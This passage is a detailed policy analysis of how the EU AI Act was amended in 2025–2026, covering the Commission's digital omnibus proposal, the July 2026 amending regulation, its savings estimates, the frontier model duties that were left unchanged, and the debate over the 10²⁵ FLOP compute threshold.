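This was true but incomplete, because the Commission can propose a change to any EU law. Regnier mentioned a simplification package due later in the year. A journalist reminded him that Virkkunen had just promised a decision on stopping the clock, depending on progress with the standards, and had said that companies should have a year to comply once the standards were final. Regnier did not contradict her. He also said that the date from which signatories would commit to the code of practice was open to discussion.

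The refusal was therefore much firmer for the model rules than for the high-risk ones. The model duties were due to begin in four weeks, too soon for Parliament and the Council to amend the Act. Bertuzzi had reported in June that the Commission's proposal was not expected until the last quarter of the year. The high-risk duties were thirteen months away, which left time for a new law. The original timetable thus protected the frontier model rules from the 2025 campaign.

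### Draghi's speech in September

Draghi returned to the AI Act on 16 September, at a Brussels conference marking the first anniversary of his report. After a longer complaint about the GDPR, he called the Act "another source of uncertainty". He said that the first rules, including the bans, had "landed without major complications", and that the codes of practice "signed by most major developers" and the Commission's guidelines had "clarified responsibilities" (Draghi, 2025, *Mario Draghi in Brussels*). He wanted to pause only the next stage, the rules for high-risk systems, until "we better understand the drawbacks".

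A year earlier, his one example of harmful AI regulation had been the compute threshold for frontier models. Now he described the code favourably and did not ask to delay the rules behind it. The most prominent critic of European regulation had moved his objection from the model rules to the other half of the Act. By then the model duties had just begun, and most large developers had accepted the code.

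His case for the pause was weaker than the small companies' case. He did not mention the missing standards, and the drawbacks of rules are hard to learn before anyone has to follow them. He also said that enforcement should rest on "ex post assessment", with authorities judging models by their real-world capabilities and demonstrated risks, which could affect frontier models. If he meant that regulators should act only after harm has occurred, this would conflict with Article 55, which requires developers to assess and reduce risks in advance. He may only have meant that officials should test actual models instead of relying on measures like training compute. He did not say which he meant, and he proposed no change to the text.

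### From refusal to a partial delay

Six days after Draghi's speech, a Commission official, Yvo Volman, told a parliamentary committee that an "overall moratorium" was not being considered, according to Euronews' *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act* (2025), which still allowed a delay to part of the Act. The next day Denmark, which had taken over the Council's presidency from Poland, asked the other governments whether the late standards could justify a pause. Agence Europe's *EU27 remain divided over potential postponement of implementation of AI Act* shows that they had not agreed. By October, Denmark's digital minister, Caroline Stage Olsen, was calling a pause legitimate.

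At a summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin on 18 November, France and Germany supported delaying the high-risk rules by a year, according to *12-month delay for EU AI Act’s high-risk regime* (Brandstätter, 2025). The French digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, said the Act's uncertainties were slowing innovation while the United States and China were ahead. *France and Germany support simplification push for digital rules* (Armangau and Genovese, 2025) reports that her German counterpart, Karsten Wildberger, preferred to build products first and then look carefully at their safety. Wildberger's approach would fit poorly with Article 55, but the two governments didn't ask to delay that article. In 2023, they and Italy had tried to keep binding rules on the most capable models out of the Act.

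News coverage sometimes blurred the distinction between the high-risk rules and the duties of model developers. heise online's *Sovereignty Summit* describes the postponed high-risk rules as rules "for large language models". The delay would benefit a company that builds a recruitment tool on a language model, but it would not postpone the duties that OpenAI or Mistral owe as model developers.

A leaked draft showed that the Commission already planned to go further than France and Germany had asked. Under the draft, the high-risk duties would apply from December 2027 instead of August 2026, a sixteen-month delay that the Commission attributed to the difficulty of producing standards. The Commission was due to present the proposal the day after the summit.

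### Objections to a delay

On 9 July, 52 experts, academics and organisations wrote to the Commission to oppose delaying or reopening the Act. The *Open letter* (2025), published by EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, urges the Commission to focus on implementing and enforcing the law. The fear that a delay would weaken the rules was reasonable, since the companies' letter had asked for time to simplify the Act as well as to prepare for it.

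In November, several members of Parliament raised a similar concern, telling Armangau and Genovese anonymously that the Commission's plan would open a "Pandora's box", increase risks for consumers and ultimately benefit American technology companies. They also suggested that those companies had stalled on the existing rules. This claim is hard to check and does not explain why so many European companies wanted more time. Members from several groups, including The Left and the liberal Renew, had already signalled that they would vote against the proposal.

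Kai Zenner, who runs the office of the German conservative Axel Voss, told Andrews that Voss and others had warned during the original negotiations that the deadlines were too short. But Zenner thought the worst outcome would be for the EU to appear to give up its plans at "a little bit of opposition". Others proposed helping companies comply instead of delaying the rules. The IAPP opinion article *Don't abandon our values* suggests a single compliance package for small companies, with legal guidance, flowcharts and checklists.

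Delay also disadvantages companies that prepared early. A company that had hired compliance staff and redesigned its product for August 2026 would have spent money that a slower competitor could now keep for longer. Virkkunen acknowledged part of this problem in June, when she said the debate had already made companies less willing to engage with the process. Eduardo Ustaran, a privacy lawyer at Hogan Lovells, told Andrews that a pause could help everyone involved, but that companies would be unwise to stop preparing. In mid-November 2025, a company selling high-risk software still could not know whether it had less than nine months to comply or more than two years.

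## The digital omnibus proposal of November 2025

The Commission proposed its changes to the AI Act on 19 November 2025, the day after the Berlin summit. The proposal, COM(2025) 836, postpones and lightens duties on AI systems but leaves the frontier model rules almost untouched. Parliament and the Council agreed on an amended version on 7 May 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026).

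A companion proposal from the European Commission, COM(2025) 837, covered data and privacy law. It would consolidate the EU's data rules into two laws, the Data Act and the GDPR, and amend both.

### How the delay would have worked

France and Germany had asked for a fixed delay of one year. The Commission instead proposed that the duties for high-risk AI systems start once help with compliance was available to companies, with final dates that would apply even if it was not.

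The Commission would decide when adequate "measures in support of compliance" were available. These could include harmonised standards, common specifications and the Commission's own guidelines, so it could take the decision while some standards were still missing. The duties would begin six months after the decision for the uses listed in Annex III, and twelve months after it for AI in regulated products. If the decision came late or not at all, they would begin on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products, whether or not the standards were ready.

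Take a company that sells software for ranking job applicants. Recruitment is on the Annex III list, so the company originally had to comply by 2 August 2026. Under the proposal, its deadline would depend on when the Commission acted:

| Commission's decision | Six months later | Duties begin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2026 | 1 June 2027 | 1 June 2027 |
| 1 September 2027 | 1 March 2028 | 2 December 2027 |
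| None | Not applicable | 2 December 2027 |

The decision would therefore matter only if the Commission took it before 2 June 2027. The standards bodies hoped to finish by the end of 2026, so the duties could plausibly have started in mid-2027. Companies would have learned the exact date only six months ahead, although Virkkunen had spoken in July of giving them a year once the standards were final.

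Europe's data protection authorities asked in *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026) whether a "moveable deadline" would undermine legal certainty, though they accepted that some reasons for the delay were at least partly objective. (The EDPB is the board of national authorities, and the EDPS supervises the EU's own institutions.) The authorities also suggested keeping the original date for some duties, such as those on transparency.

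#### Systems already on sale

The Commission also proposed moving the cut-off date for existing systems along with the start date, so the delay would have exempted more systems until their next significant design change.

Suppose the recruitment company sells its first copy in November 2027 and the duties begin that December. The Commission explained in the proposal that the date of the first sale counts for every later copy of the same type. The company could keep selling the unchanged product to new customers for years without complying. Under the original timetable, the same product would have had to comply from its first sale. Companies update software often, so a lot would depend on which updates authorities count as significant changes. Systems intended for public authorities would have to comply by August 2030 in any case.

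The EDPB and EDPS, which had opposed any exemption for existing systems since 2021, objected to this wider exemption. The Commission defended the delay in its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied the proposal. It conceded that people would wait longer for the Act to protect their fundamental rights, but argued that starting on time could make the rules extremely costly or impossible to apply. That is a reasonable defence of a temporary delay, but it doesn't explain why a product first sold during the delay should stay exempt afterwards.

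### Lighter duties for companies

From February 2025, companies that provided or used AI systems had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. The Commission wanted to replace this duty with a requirement that it and the member states "encourage" companies to train their staff. It argued that a single rule for every company was ineffective and burdened small firms. In the Commission's survey of companies that had pledged to follow parts of the Act early, 54% reported extra costs because they were unsure what the rule required. The EDPB and EDPS wanted to keep the duty and publish guidance on it, which seems a better way to address that uncertainty. Either way, companies using high-risk systems would still have to assign human oversight to trained people.

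The Commission also proposed to stop requiring providers to register Annex III systems that they judge not to be high-risk. Providers enter these systems in a public database, where rejected applicants and employers can look up why a company considers its recruitment tool exempt. Under the proposal, the company would still document its assessment but show it only to authorities that asked. The Commission called registration disproportionate for systems that pose no significant risk.

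The case for this change is the weakest of those for the changes to high-risk rules. It assumes that providers classify their systems correctly, which the database helps outsiders check. The EDPB and EDPS warned that providers would be tempted to claim the exemption without proper analysis. They also pointed out that the Commission expected the change to save only €100 per company, for at most 1,485 companies.

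Some relief depended on a company's size. Small and medium-sized firms could already submit simpler technical documentation and faced lower maximum fines. The Commission proposed to extend these advantages to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the definition of a medium-sized business. It also proposed to let all small and medium-sized firms, not just the very smallest, use a simplified quality management system. The EDPB and EDPS replied that headcount is a poor guide to how much harm a system can do, because a small company's software can reach many people.

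#### Testing for bias and marking AI content

To find out whether a recruitment tool disadvantages an ethnic group, a developer may need to know the ethnicity of people in its test data. EU data protection law generally prohibits companies from processing such information. The AI Act made an exception for providers of high-risk systems, and the Commission proposed extending this exception to providers and users of all AI systems and models. They could use sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough to detect and correct bias. They could not pass the sensitive data on and would have to delete it once they had corrected the bias.

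The EDPB and EDPS supported the idea in principle, since undetected bias can also cause harm. But they objected that the Commission had lowered the test from "strictly necessary" to "necessary". They also wanted to limit the exception for other systems and models to cases where bias could have serious effects. Frontier developers could have used the exception too, though it would not have reduced their duties under Article 55.

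The last of these changes concerned the Act's requirement that providers of generative AI mark its output in a machine-readable way. Businesses had complained that adding this marking to existing products was difficult and expensive. The Commission proposed to extend the deadline by six months, to 2 February 2027, for systems already on sale before 2 August 2026. This would have helped developers like OpenAI and Google with their chatbots and image generators, but the marking requirement is separate from the frontier model rules.

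### More work for the AI Office

The Commission also proposed to give the AI Office sole responsibility for supervising AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. If OpenAI sold a recruitment assistant based on one of its models, the office would supervise it, but a national authority would supervise a similar assistant that a German start-up built on the same model. National authorities would also keep supervising AI in regulated products, but the office would take over AI systems that form part of the largest online platforms and search engines.

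The European Commission argued that few experts can oversee such complex systems and that a company would find it easier to deal with one regulator than with 27. The EDPB and EDPS also saw advantages in centralisation, but worried that national authorities might be unable to step in if the AI Office chose not to act against a system.

The proposal could help or hinder enforcement of the frontier model rules. The Commission expected the AI Office to learn about models by supervising the systems built on them. But there would be at least 230 such systems, plus up to 100 on large platforms, by the Commission's estimate, and the office would have to handle complaints, serious incidents and some checks before sale. The Commission estimated that this work and an EU-level testing environment would need 53 posts, 38 of them new and 15 filled by existing staff, whom it described as fully occupied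 with implementing the Act. If recruitment fell behind, the same staff would have to cover both the new tasks and the frontier model rules.

### What changed for general-purpose models

Chapter V covers general-purpose models in Articles 51 to 56. The Commission proposed no change to Articles 51 and 52, which determine which models belong in the top tier, so the 10²⁵ FLOP presumption would stay. It also proposed no change to the ordinary duties in Article 53, the rules on EU representatives in Article 54 or the frontier duties in Article 55.

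The European Union's proposal would change only paragraph 6 of Article 56, which covers codes of practice. The Commission proposed giving up its power to grant a code "general validity" across the EU, and a few similar powers, because it wanted to impose uniform conditions only where strictly necessary. It would still have to publish an assessment of whether codes cover Articles 53 and 55, taking "utmost account" of the views of the AI Board, which represents the member states. It would also keep its separate power to write common rules if there were no adequate code.

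This is a small concession. Companies that had signed the July 2025 code could use it as before. General validity might have given the code more weight against companies that refused to sign, such as Meta, but the Act doesn't define its effect on them. The change would not have reduced the testing or incident reporting required of any developer.

The Commission also proposed no delays for model developers. The deadline for older models remained August 2027, and the Commission could still investigate and fine developers from August 2026. It proposed delaying the high-risk rules mainly because standards and national authorities were not ready, which did not apply to frontier models.

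### How the Commission calculated the savings

The Commission estimated that the AI proposal would save between €297.2 million and €433.2 million a year. It derived the total as follows:

| Change | Calculation | Annual saving |
|---|---|---|
| No staff training duty | 1.65 million companies × 13.5% that use AI × €1,000 | €222.75 million |
| Delay to high-risk duties | 34% × (€100–500 million compliance + €100 million verification) | €68–204 million |
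| Central supervision | 62 fewer public posts × €60,000 | €3.7 million |
| Relief for small mid-caps | 1,250 companies × 25% × €8,000 | €2.5 million |
| No registration of exempted systems | 1,485 companies × 2.5 hours × €40 | €148,500 |

More than half of the total comes from the training duty, which has little to do with the high-risk rules that dominated the debate. The €1,000 per company is a rough guess. The European Commission had survey answers from only 44 companies, almost half of them large, and assumed the average cost would be much lower than these companies reported.

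The estimate for the delay rests on the same survey, in which respondents estimated how much more the high-risk duties would cost without standards. A fifth expected an increase of more than 80%, about 13% expected 50 to 80%, and about 27% expected 20 to 50%. The rest gave no figure. Taking 80% for the first group and the midpoint for the other two, the average is 34% only if everyone who gave no figure expected no increase. Excluding them would raise the average to about 57% and the saving to between €113 million and €340 million. On the other hand, the Commission lists this saving as recurring every year, while the delay would last at most sixteen months.

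The Commission's figure of 1,250 small mid-caps also seems to be wrong. The Commission starts with 38,000 such companies in the EU and assumes that 41% use AI, that a third of those also develop it, and that a tenth of the developers fall under the high-risk rules. That gives about 520 companies. Leaving out the 41% gives roughly the published figure. The error amounts to less than €1.5 million a year, but a more careful review should have caught it.

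Eunews (2025) reported that simplifications for small and mid-sized companies, including simpler documentation, would save at least €225 million a year. But the Commission attributes only €2.5 million of this to the relief for small mid-caps. The Eunews figure probably also includes the saving from the training duty, which brings the total to €225.25 million. The much larger saving in the European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025), up to €5 billion by 2029, covers the whole digital package.

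None of these savings come from the frontier model rules.

### The missing impact assessment

The Commission normally prepares an impact assessment for major legislation, comparing options and their effects. For the AI proposal it published only a staff working document, arguing that the amendments were "technical in nature" and left no options it could meaningfully compare. It had consulted the public that autumn, receiving 513 responses to a call for evidence on the digital package.

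The Jacques Delors Centre, a Berlin think tank, rejected this description of the package. It argued that the Commission was proposing substantive changes without properly assessing their effects, and that any loss of fundamental rights protection could expose the new laws to court challenges. It also called the savings calculation "overly simplistic" and one-sided.

The Commission's claim that there were no options to compare is hard to accept. France and Germany had suggested a fixed one-year delay, and the Commission could have delayed only the duties for which standards were missing, or kept the old cut-off date for systems already on sale. Its two documents are also slightly inconsistent. In the proposal, it wrote that it did not expect the changes to alter the Act's impact on fundamental rights, but in the staff document it accepted that the delay could postpone some of the benefits.

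This was part of a wider dispute over how the Commission prepares urgent laws. The European Ombudsman investigated complaints from civil society groups about three earlier proposals, on sustainability rules, migrant smuggling and farming, for which the Commission had cited urgency and published no impact assessments. The complaints did not concern the AI Act, and RegWatchEurope, a network of national bodies that scrutinise new regulation, notes that the Ombudsman investigated only one omnibus package.

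The consultation didn't produce agreement either. In the call for evidence, NGOs, trade unions and members of the public warned the Commission not to lower the Act's level of protection. Consumer groups feared that delays would discourage companies from investing in compliance. The Commission replied in the staff document that it was not changing the Act's scope or the requirements for each level of risk. That is true of the main high-risk requirements, but the Commission also proposed to drop the training duty, which had already been in force for nine months.

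### Where the proposal fell short for industry

Many companies had asked for more than the Commission offered. EAIF (2025), which represents European AI start-ups, wanted the omnibus to make the EU's digital laws more consistent with one another. In the call for evidence, companies and business associations often asked for compliance with one EU law to count under others. A maker of medical software, for example, could then reuse more of its work under medical device law. The Commission proposed some simpler procedures for the bodies that check such products, but mostly promised guidance on how the laws fit together. It also left unclear terms such as "safety component" to be clarified in future guidelines.

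Small companies had a more specific reason to be disappointed, because under the Commission's final dates they could still have had to comply without a standard. The Commission adopted the six-month period that the European DIGITAL SME Alliance had asked for, but only for Annex III uses.

The companies behind the July letter had also asked for a two-year pause for model developers, which the proposal did not include. But industry disagreed about how far to go. The Commission reported that respondents from all groups, including businesses, wanted targeted changes rather than a major overhaul of the Act because they valued legal certainty.

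## The amending law of July 2026 and what it changed for frontier models

Parliament and the Council adopted an amended version of the Commission's proposal in the summer of 2026 as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later, shortly before most high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August. The regulation postpones those duties, moves AI in machinery to a separate law and bans "nudifier" apps, which turn ordinary photos of people into nude images. It does not change the duties on frontier models or the date for enforcing them, but it affects frontier developers in other ways, mostly through the chatbots and image generators they sell.

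### The positions in March 2026

Parliament and the Council agreed on most points before they started to negotiate. The Commission had proposed starting the high-risk duties once help with compliance was ready, with fixed dates as final deadlines. Parliament and the Council both rejected this and chose those fixed dates as the start dates, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Both also restored the stricter test for using sensitive data to look for bias and added a ban on nudifier apps, which the Commission had not proposed.

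Parliament adopted its position on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. It wanted providers of existing generative AI systems to mark their output by November 2026, while the Council kept the Commission's date of February 2027. It also wanted to soften, but keep, companies' duty to train their staff in AI.

The serious disagreement was about AI inside regulated products. Annex I of the AI Act lists product safety laws in two sections. For products in Section A, such as medical devices and toys, manufacturers must follow the Act's high-risk requirements as well as the product's own safety law. For products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, hardly any of the Act applies directly, and the EU writes comparable AI requirements into each product law instead. Parliament wanted to move all twelve laws in Section A to Section B. The Council had suggested this only for machinery.

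### Why the April session failed

The negotiators met on 28 April for the last scheduled session, according to IAPP's *Notes from the AI Governance Center*. They gave up after about twelve hours. According to Bracy's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*, they had already agreed on the new dates for the high-risk rules but could not agree on Parliament's plan for the product laws.

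German industry wanted that plan. Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, supported lighter rules for industrial AI because sectoral laws already covered many products, and a spokesperson for Siemens called for an end to "double regulation". Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's negotiators, objected that a complete shift would split the Act into "twelve separate compliance logics". A company that makes only insulin pumps would find it easier to follow one law than two, but a company that sells the same AI component for pumps, toys and lifts could have to follow three versions of the same requirement.

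Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of DIGITALEUROPE, told Bracy that the extra time was a chance to avoid "up to 31 billion euros in unnecessary compliance costs". She gave no source, but the amount matches Mueller's inflated estimate from 2021.

The failure left companies at risk of having to meet the duties for Annex III systems while the standards were still missing, which would have happened without a new law by 2 August. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green MEP, said that Big Tech was "probably popping champagne" while European companies that had done their homework faced "regulatory chaos". Nothing in the reports on the session suggests that the negotiators argued about frontier models.

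### The deal and the votes

The negotiators reached a deal on 7 May after nine more hours of talks, according to Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026). Parliament got its way on machinery, one of the twelve product laws. The other eleven stay in Section A, but the Commission must specify by August 2027 where they already protect people at least as well as the AI Act does. It can then limit the Act's overlapping duties for those products.

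The member states' ambassadors confirmed the text on 13 May. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release, and the Council followed on 29 June. Support in Parliament had fallen a lot since March, possibly because the machinery compromise pleased neither the members who wanted twelve exceptions nor those who wanted none.

### The original Act, the proposal and the adopted law

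| Provision | AI Act, 2024 | Proposal, November 2025 | Adopted law, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties, Annex III uses | 2 August 2026 | Six months after a Commission decision, 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties, regulated products | 2 August 2027 | Twelve months after a decision, 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk systems already on sale | Exempt until a significant design change, if sold before August 2026 | Cut-off moves with the start date | As proposed |
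| AI in machinery | High-risk duties apply directly | No change | Machinery law, with matching requirements by August 2028 |
| Marking AI content, existing systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 February 2027 | 2 December 2026 |
| Nudifier apps and child sexual abuse material | No specific ban | No specific ban | Banned from 2 December 2026 |
| Staff training | Companies must ensure sufficient knowledge | Commission and member states encourage it | Companies must support it, but need not guarantee a level |
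| Annex III systems judged not high-risk | Provider registers them | No registration | Provider registers them with less information |
| Sensitive data for bias testing | High-risk providers, if strictly necessary | All providers and users, if necessary | All providers and users, if strictly necessary |
| AI Office's supervision of AI systems | Systems built on the provider's own model | Sole responsibility, plus AI in the largest platforms | As proposed, extended to company groups |
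| Codes of practice for models | Commission may give them general validity | Power removed | Power removed |
| Presumption of systemic risk | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | No change | No change |
| Frontier duties in Article 55 | From August 2025 | No change | No change |
| Investigations and fines for model developers | From August 2026 | No change | No change |

The fixed dates give companies certainty and possibly more time than the Commission intended, since its proposal could have started the duties for Annex III systems in mid-2027. Under the adopted law, the duties start in December 2027, whether the standards are ready a year earlier or still missing, although the legislators asked the Commission to have support in place "in due time".

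The machinery change affects, for example, a factory robot that uses a camera to stop when a worker comes too close. Because the AI is a safety component, the manufacturer would have had to meet the high-risk requirements under the original AI Act. Now the Commission must write matching requirements into the annex of the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. If the Commission does this properly and on time, the robot will have to meet much the same requirements under a different law.

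The legislators also narrowed the definition of a safety component. AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts as one, unless its failure would endanger people's health or safety.

Law firms' summaries of the smaller changes are not always reliable. Cooley, for instance, says the training duty has shifted to the Commission and the member states, but Article 4 still begins with a duty on companies.

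### What changed in Articles 51 to 56

The legislators changed only one of the six articles on general-purpose models, Article 56, and only its sixth paragraph. The Commission can no longer give a code of practice general validity across the EU. The legislators explained that codes have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity, so the Commission did not need to approve them by a formal legal act. Developers may still rely on a code that the Commission finds adequate, so the change did not disadvantage companies that had signed the July 2025 code.

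The other five articles are unchanged. Developers must still notify the Commission of the same models, test them in the same way, and report serious incidents. The Commission can still adjust the compute threshold by delegated act.

The amending law did not change the date for enforcing these duties. It left the articles on the Commission's powers over model developers and the article on fines unchanged, so they all took effect on 2 August 2026. Cooley also lists the model duties and the AI Office's enforcement powers among the parts of the Act that the law does not change.

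The legislators also missed an easy chance to extend the Commission's general power to request compliance measures from model developers to cover Article 55. That article has been left out since 2024, so the backlash did not cause the omission.

### How the AI Office's powers grew

The law gave the AI Office much stronger powers over AI systems, but not over models. As the Commission had proposed, the office is now solely responsible for supervising most systems, such as ChatGPT, that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The Council extended this to companies in the same group, so a developer can't escape the office's supervision by putting its model and its chatbot into separate subsidiaries.

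The office also supervises AI that is part of the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities remain responsible for AI in regulated products and critical infrastructure, and for most AI that police, border authorities, courts and banks provide or use in their work. If a national authority suspects that a company the office supervises has broken the rules, it can ask the office to act, and the office must reply within four months.

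The amending law sets out the AI Office's new powers in four articles. The office can order a company to give it access to an AI system and explain how the system works. It can enter the company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. If the company offers to fix a problem, the office can make that promise binding. It can also impose fines, and daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover until the company complies.

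None of this applies directly to the frontier model rules. Suppose a developer sells an image generator that doesn't mark its output. The office could search the developer's premises in Dublin for evidence. If the same developer skipped the risk assessment that Article 55 requires, the office could demand documents and test the model, but the articles on models give it no comparable right to search.

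The two kinds of investigation may overlap in practice. The office may use what it learns from supervising a system for any purpose under the AI Act, which includes the frontier model rules. If inspectors investigating unmarked images found evidence of a missing risk assessment, they could probably use that evidence to enforce those rules. A developer would have good reason to challenge such use in court.

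The law also requires that the AI Office receive "adequate resources", including enough permanent staff with technical expertise. The guarantee is weak because it sets no number of posts and leaves the normal budget procedure in place. The new work on systems could still draw staff away from the frontier model rules.

### New duties for frontier developers' products

The nudifier ban covers ordinary image generators as well as purpose-built apps. A company may not sell an image generator in the EU if people can foreseeably and repeatedly use it to make such pictures and the company has not taken reasonable steps to prevent this. Those steps could include removing certain images from the training data, training the model to refuse requests, or filtering the output. The company must also correct misuse that it observes or that others report. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative who co-led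 the file in Parliament, told a press conference that "we all know what Grok and X did", according to Eunews. The AI Office is responsible for enforcing the ban against xAI because xAI develops both Grok and the model behind it.

The ban makes the Act stricter for frontier developers, but it isn't specific to the frontier tier, since a small company with a modest image model has to follow it too.

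A less noticeable change affects companies that build high-risk systems on someone else's model. The Act already required them to agree in writing with their suppliers on the information and technical access they need to comply. The amending law explicitly adds AI model suppliers to this requirement and makes breaches punishable by fines. A start-up that builds recruitment software on one of Anthropic's models will therefore be able to insist on this help, but only from December 2027, because the duty falls under the high-risk rules.

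Frontier developers also had to mark the output of their existing products by 2 December 2026, two months earlier than the Commission had proposed. They may now use sensitive data to find and correct serious biases in their models, if this is strictly necessary and they do some extra work.

### Indirect effects of the delay

The later start of the high-risk rules affects frontier models through the products that other companies build on them. A company that sells employers a recruitment tool based on GPT, for example, has another sixteen months before it must manage the tool's risks and design it for human oversight. Until then, it has less reason to ask OpenAI difficult questions about the model's accuracy and limits, although Article 53 already requires model developers to give such companies basic information.

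The exemption for systems already on sale may matter less for these products than for simpler software. Developers often replace their models, and switching a product to a newer model may well count as a significant change to its design, which would end the exemption. The law does not settle whether such a switch counts.

The delay also gives some relief to frontier developers that sell high-risk products. If OpenAI sold a recruitment assistant, it would get the same extra sixteen months as a German start-up, but its duties for the underlying model would still apply.

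### Why the negotiators left the model rules in place

No negotiator seems to have explained in public why the frontier model rules stayed the same. The talks were private, and the statements after the deal are mostly about deadlines, machinery and nudifier apps. Michael McNamara, the Irish liberal who co-led the file with Kokalari, came closest to giving a reason when he told Parliament in June that the law was about extending some timelines "while preserving the AI Act's architecture". He didn't mention the model rules, although they are a large part of that architecture.

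Axel Voss, who negotiated for the conservative EPP group, said of the nudifier ban that he and his colleagues had been "careful not to regulate technology as such, but rather its harmful applications" (EPP Group). Applied generally, that principle would count against the frontier tier, since France, Germany and Italy used nearly the same argument in 2023 to oppose binding rules on models.

The simplest explanation is that the Commission hadn't proposed changing the model rules, but the negotiators weren't limited to its proposal. They added the nudifier ban and the machinery change, neither of which the Commission had proposed, and could also have raised the compute threshold. In November 2025, a group quoted by Euronews had complained that the proposal didn't raise the "outdated" threshold.

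The reasons for the delay probably mattered more. Legislators justified it by saying that standards and national authorities were not ready on time, but frontier developers depend on neither. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) also noted that the model duties already applied, unlike most of the high-risk rules. Suspending duties that most large developers had publicly agreed to meet would have been awkward.

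The politics of the spring may also explain why negotiators avoided a new argument about frontier models. The companies behind the April dispute made machines and medical devices, and Article 55 does not apply to them. With the August deadline so close, such an argument could also have prevented the delay that everyone had already agreed on. These explanations are plausible, but they are inferences from the timing and from who was complaining.

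### Opposing verdicts

Reuters called the amended AI rules "watered-down". The law firm Linklaters used the same phrase for the simplifications, which it considered modest to begin with. Both descriptions are partly right, because Parliament and the Council weakened the Act but also removed some of the relief the Commission had offered.

#### Cosmetic changes

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amending law does little to change that. In Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU only bought time. She writes that the Act's problems lie in its design. One set of standards has to work for hospitals, police forces and schools, and few assessment bodies are qualified to check a product under several laws at once. Companies waiting for a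 standard now may still not have one when the new deadline arrives.

She is right about the core of the high-risk rules. The requirements on risk management, data and human oversight remain, and most providers just get more time. But "cosmetic" understates the other changes. The nudifier ban, which she welcomes, is new, and machinery has moved to another law. The later cut-off date for existing systems could also exempt some products for years after the delay ends.

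Raposo also criticises the legislators for not changing the compute threshold, because only a few frontier developers can tell with confidence whether a model crosses it. The objection is fairly weak because those developers are the ones who most need to know. The amending law changed almost nothing in the frontier model rules.

#### A loss of protection

Rights groups see the law as a serious step backwards. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus*, which summarises a joint analysis with EDRi, Amnesty International and others, calls it a rollback of safeguards "before they even apply". The groups object to the delay, the machinery change and the wider use of sensitive data. They are relieved that providers must still register systems they judge not to be high-risk, but point out that the public will see less information about those systems. They also fear that, with this precedent, companies that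 dislike a new law may try again to weaken it before it applies.

The objection to the delay is well founded. People who apply for jobs or loans will wait sixteen months longer for protection, and many systems sold in the meantime will stay exempt after that. The groups' claim that the bans came "at the last minute" is weaker, because Parliament and the Council had both included a nudifier ban in their positions in March.

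For machinery, the outcome depends on the requirements the Commission writes. The groups worry that machinery law deals with physical safety and will miss systems that monitor workers or set their pace. The new requirements are meant to cover health and safety. But Annex III also lists AI used to monitor and manage workers, so the high-risk rules should still cover many of these systems, even in factories whose machines those rules no longer cover directly.

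None of the lost safeguards on the groups' list is a frontier model rule. The largest model developers kept all their existing duties, and the AI Office now has the power to search their premises. In their case, at least, it is hard to accept the criticism, reported by Reuters, that Europe was caving in to Big Tech. The delay does help those that sell high-risk products, but it also helps thousands of smaller companies.

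#### Too little relief

Business groups welcomed parts of the law but were disappointed by its limits. Linklaters welcomed the delay and the machinery exemption. DIGITALEUROPE also applauded the exemption but called the deal a "missed opportunity" for medical technology, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal May 2026* (2026). It said that 95% of Europe's medical technology companies are start-ups or other small and medium-sized firms, and that they still face overlapping duties.

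That complaint is fair for now, because medical devices remain in Section A. The Commission may remove some of the overlap by August 2027, but only where medical device law already offers equivalent protection. Companies won't know until then which of the AI Act's duties they can stop preparing for.

Industry is also right that the negotiators cut back the relief the Commission proposed. They kept a softer form of the training duty, kept the registration requirement, and restored the strict test for sensitive data. Companies will probably save a good deal less than the Commission estimated, because most of the predicted savings came from abolishing the training duty.

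## The dispute over the compute threshold

The amending law kept the threshold for the frontier tier at 10²⁵ FLOP, but the Commission can still shrink the tier by delegated act, for instance by raising the threshold to 10²⁶. Governments and companies have asked for a higher threshold since 2025. Some think the number is out of date, while others mainly want to spare European developers.

### How to estimate training compute

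For a language model, a common approximation is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words and pieces of words it is trained on. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two of these, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four.

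Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. It trained the smaller Llama 3 70B, which has 70 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens.

| Model | Calculation | Training compute | Above 10²⁵? | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Yes | No |
| Llama 3 70B | 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | No | No |

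Under the present rule, only the larger model is presumed to pose systemic risk. With a threshold of 10²⁶, neither model would be. Meta would have had to train the larger model on about 41 trillion tokens to reach that threshold. The smaller model would cross the present threshold at about 24 trillion tokens, so a developer can become subject to the presumption by training a model longer, without making it bigger.

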